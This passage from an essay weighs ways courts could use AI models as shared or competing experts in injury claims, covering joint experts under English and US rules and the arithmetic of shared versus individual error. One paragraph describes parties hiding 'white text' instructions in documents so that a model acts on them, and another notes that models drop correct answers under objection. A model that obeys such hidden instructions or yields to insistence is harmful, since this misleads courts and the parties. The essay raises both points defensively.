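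Two models could hold the same discussion in seconds, but there is little reason to expect a better result. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, models became more confident as they read each other's arguments. Other models drop correct answers when somebody objects. If the insurer's model gave way to the claimant's, the judge couldn't tell whether the claimant's argument was better or just more insistent.

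Exchanging files would be more informative than exchanging arguments. Suppose, as before, that the claimant's file lacks the lifting video and the insurer's lacks the nerve scan, and that their models score the worker at 40 and 20. Each side then gives its model both items without changing the prompt. If the new scores are 31 and 29, the missing documents caused most of the gap. If they are 38 and 22, the prompts or the models are the more likely cause, and the parties can swap those next. Nobody appears to have tried this in a real case, but it finds the source of the disagreement, as a good joint statement should.

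### Joint experts and a shared model

The other option is to stop each side from hiring its own expert. Under English Rule 35.7, the court can order the parties to use a single joint expert. If they can't agree on an expert, the court can choose one from a list they supply or decide on another way to select one. Each side may send the expert instructions, with a copy to the other side, and both are normally liable for the fee. They can also put written questions to the expert about the report.

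In the United States, Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets a judge appoint an expert, and the parties may nominate candidates. The expert must report any findings to both sides, and either side may question the expert before trial, call them as a witness and cross-examine them. The parties can still call their own experts. American judges seldom use this power, partly because they are reluctant to interfere with how the parties present their cases.

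A joint expert has no retaining party to favour, so appointing one removes the cause of the allegiance effect instead of trying to correct it. But the expert still has their own views. If the court had appointed the insurance-minded Dr Brandt, the claimant would have had no expert to contradict him. The English Court of Appeal recognised this danger in *Daniels v Walker* (2000), holding that a party with good reason to challenge a joint expert's report may be allowed to consult another expert.

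A jointly chosen model could work in much the same way. The parties would agree on the model and its version, the question, the documents and the number of runs. A neutral person would run it without naming a client, send every result to both sides, and answer for how the work was done. That person would have to be the appointed expert, since the court needs somebody to question and the model can't take responsibility.

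The parties could still influence the result. Lauwers's example suggests they would argue over whether to ask how much capacity the worker has lost or how much she has left, so the neutral should probably ask both questions. A party might also hide instructions in its documents. The Civil Justice Council's interim report warns about "white text", which a person reading the page can't see but a model still processes. The neutral would need to remove any such text before the first run.

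The main objection to a shared model is that its mistakes would be shared too. Suppose a model scores injured workers 3 points too low on average, and each point is worth £2,000. Human joint experts, let's say, are right on average but miss by a typical 8 points in either direction. If b is the shared error, σ the typical individual error, k the value of a point and N the number of claims, then the total error is about

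$$\text{shared model: } Nbk \qquad\qquad \text{separate experts: } \sigma k\sqrt{N}$$

Over 1,000 claims, the model moves £6 million from workers to insurers. The experts' mistakes mostly cancel out, leaving a typical net error of about £500,000 in one direction or the other. (This ignores the model's random errors, which would also mostly cancel.)

The same figures can also be used to argue for the model. For any one worker, an error of 3 points is better than a typical error of 8, and somebody underpaid by £16,000 gets little comfort from a stranger being overpaid by as much. A shared error is also easier to correct once somebody finds it. The flaw in FST came to light in one case, and its discovery helped a defendant in another, whereas a fault in Dr Brandt's judgement is not evidence of a fault in the next doctor's.

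A shared model is therefore an improvement only if someone looks for its errors, and the parties are not equally able to do that. An insurer with a thousand claims a year can learn which models give low scores and "agree" to one of them, while a worker who makes one claim in her life can't. The selection effect would then return through the choice of a supposedly neutral model, and a side-swap test would not detect it. A court could make this kind of selection harder by drawing the model at random from an approved list and publishing how each listed model scores the same past claims.
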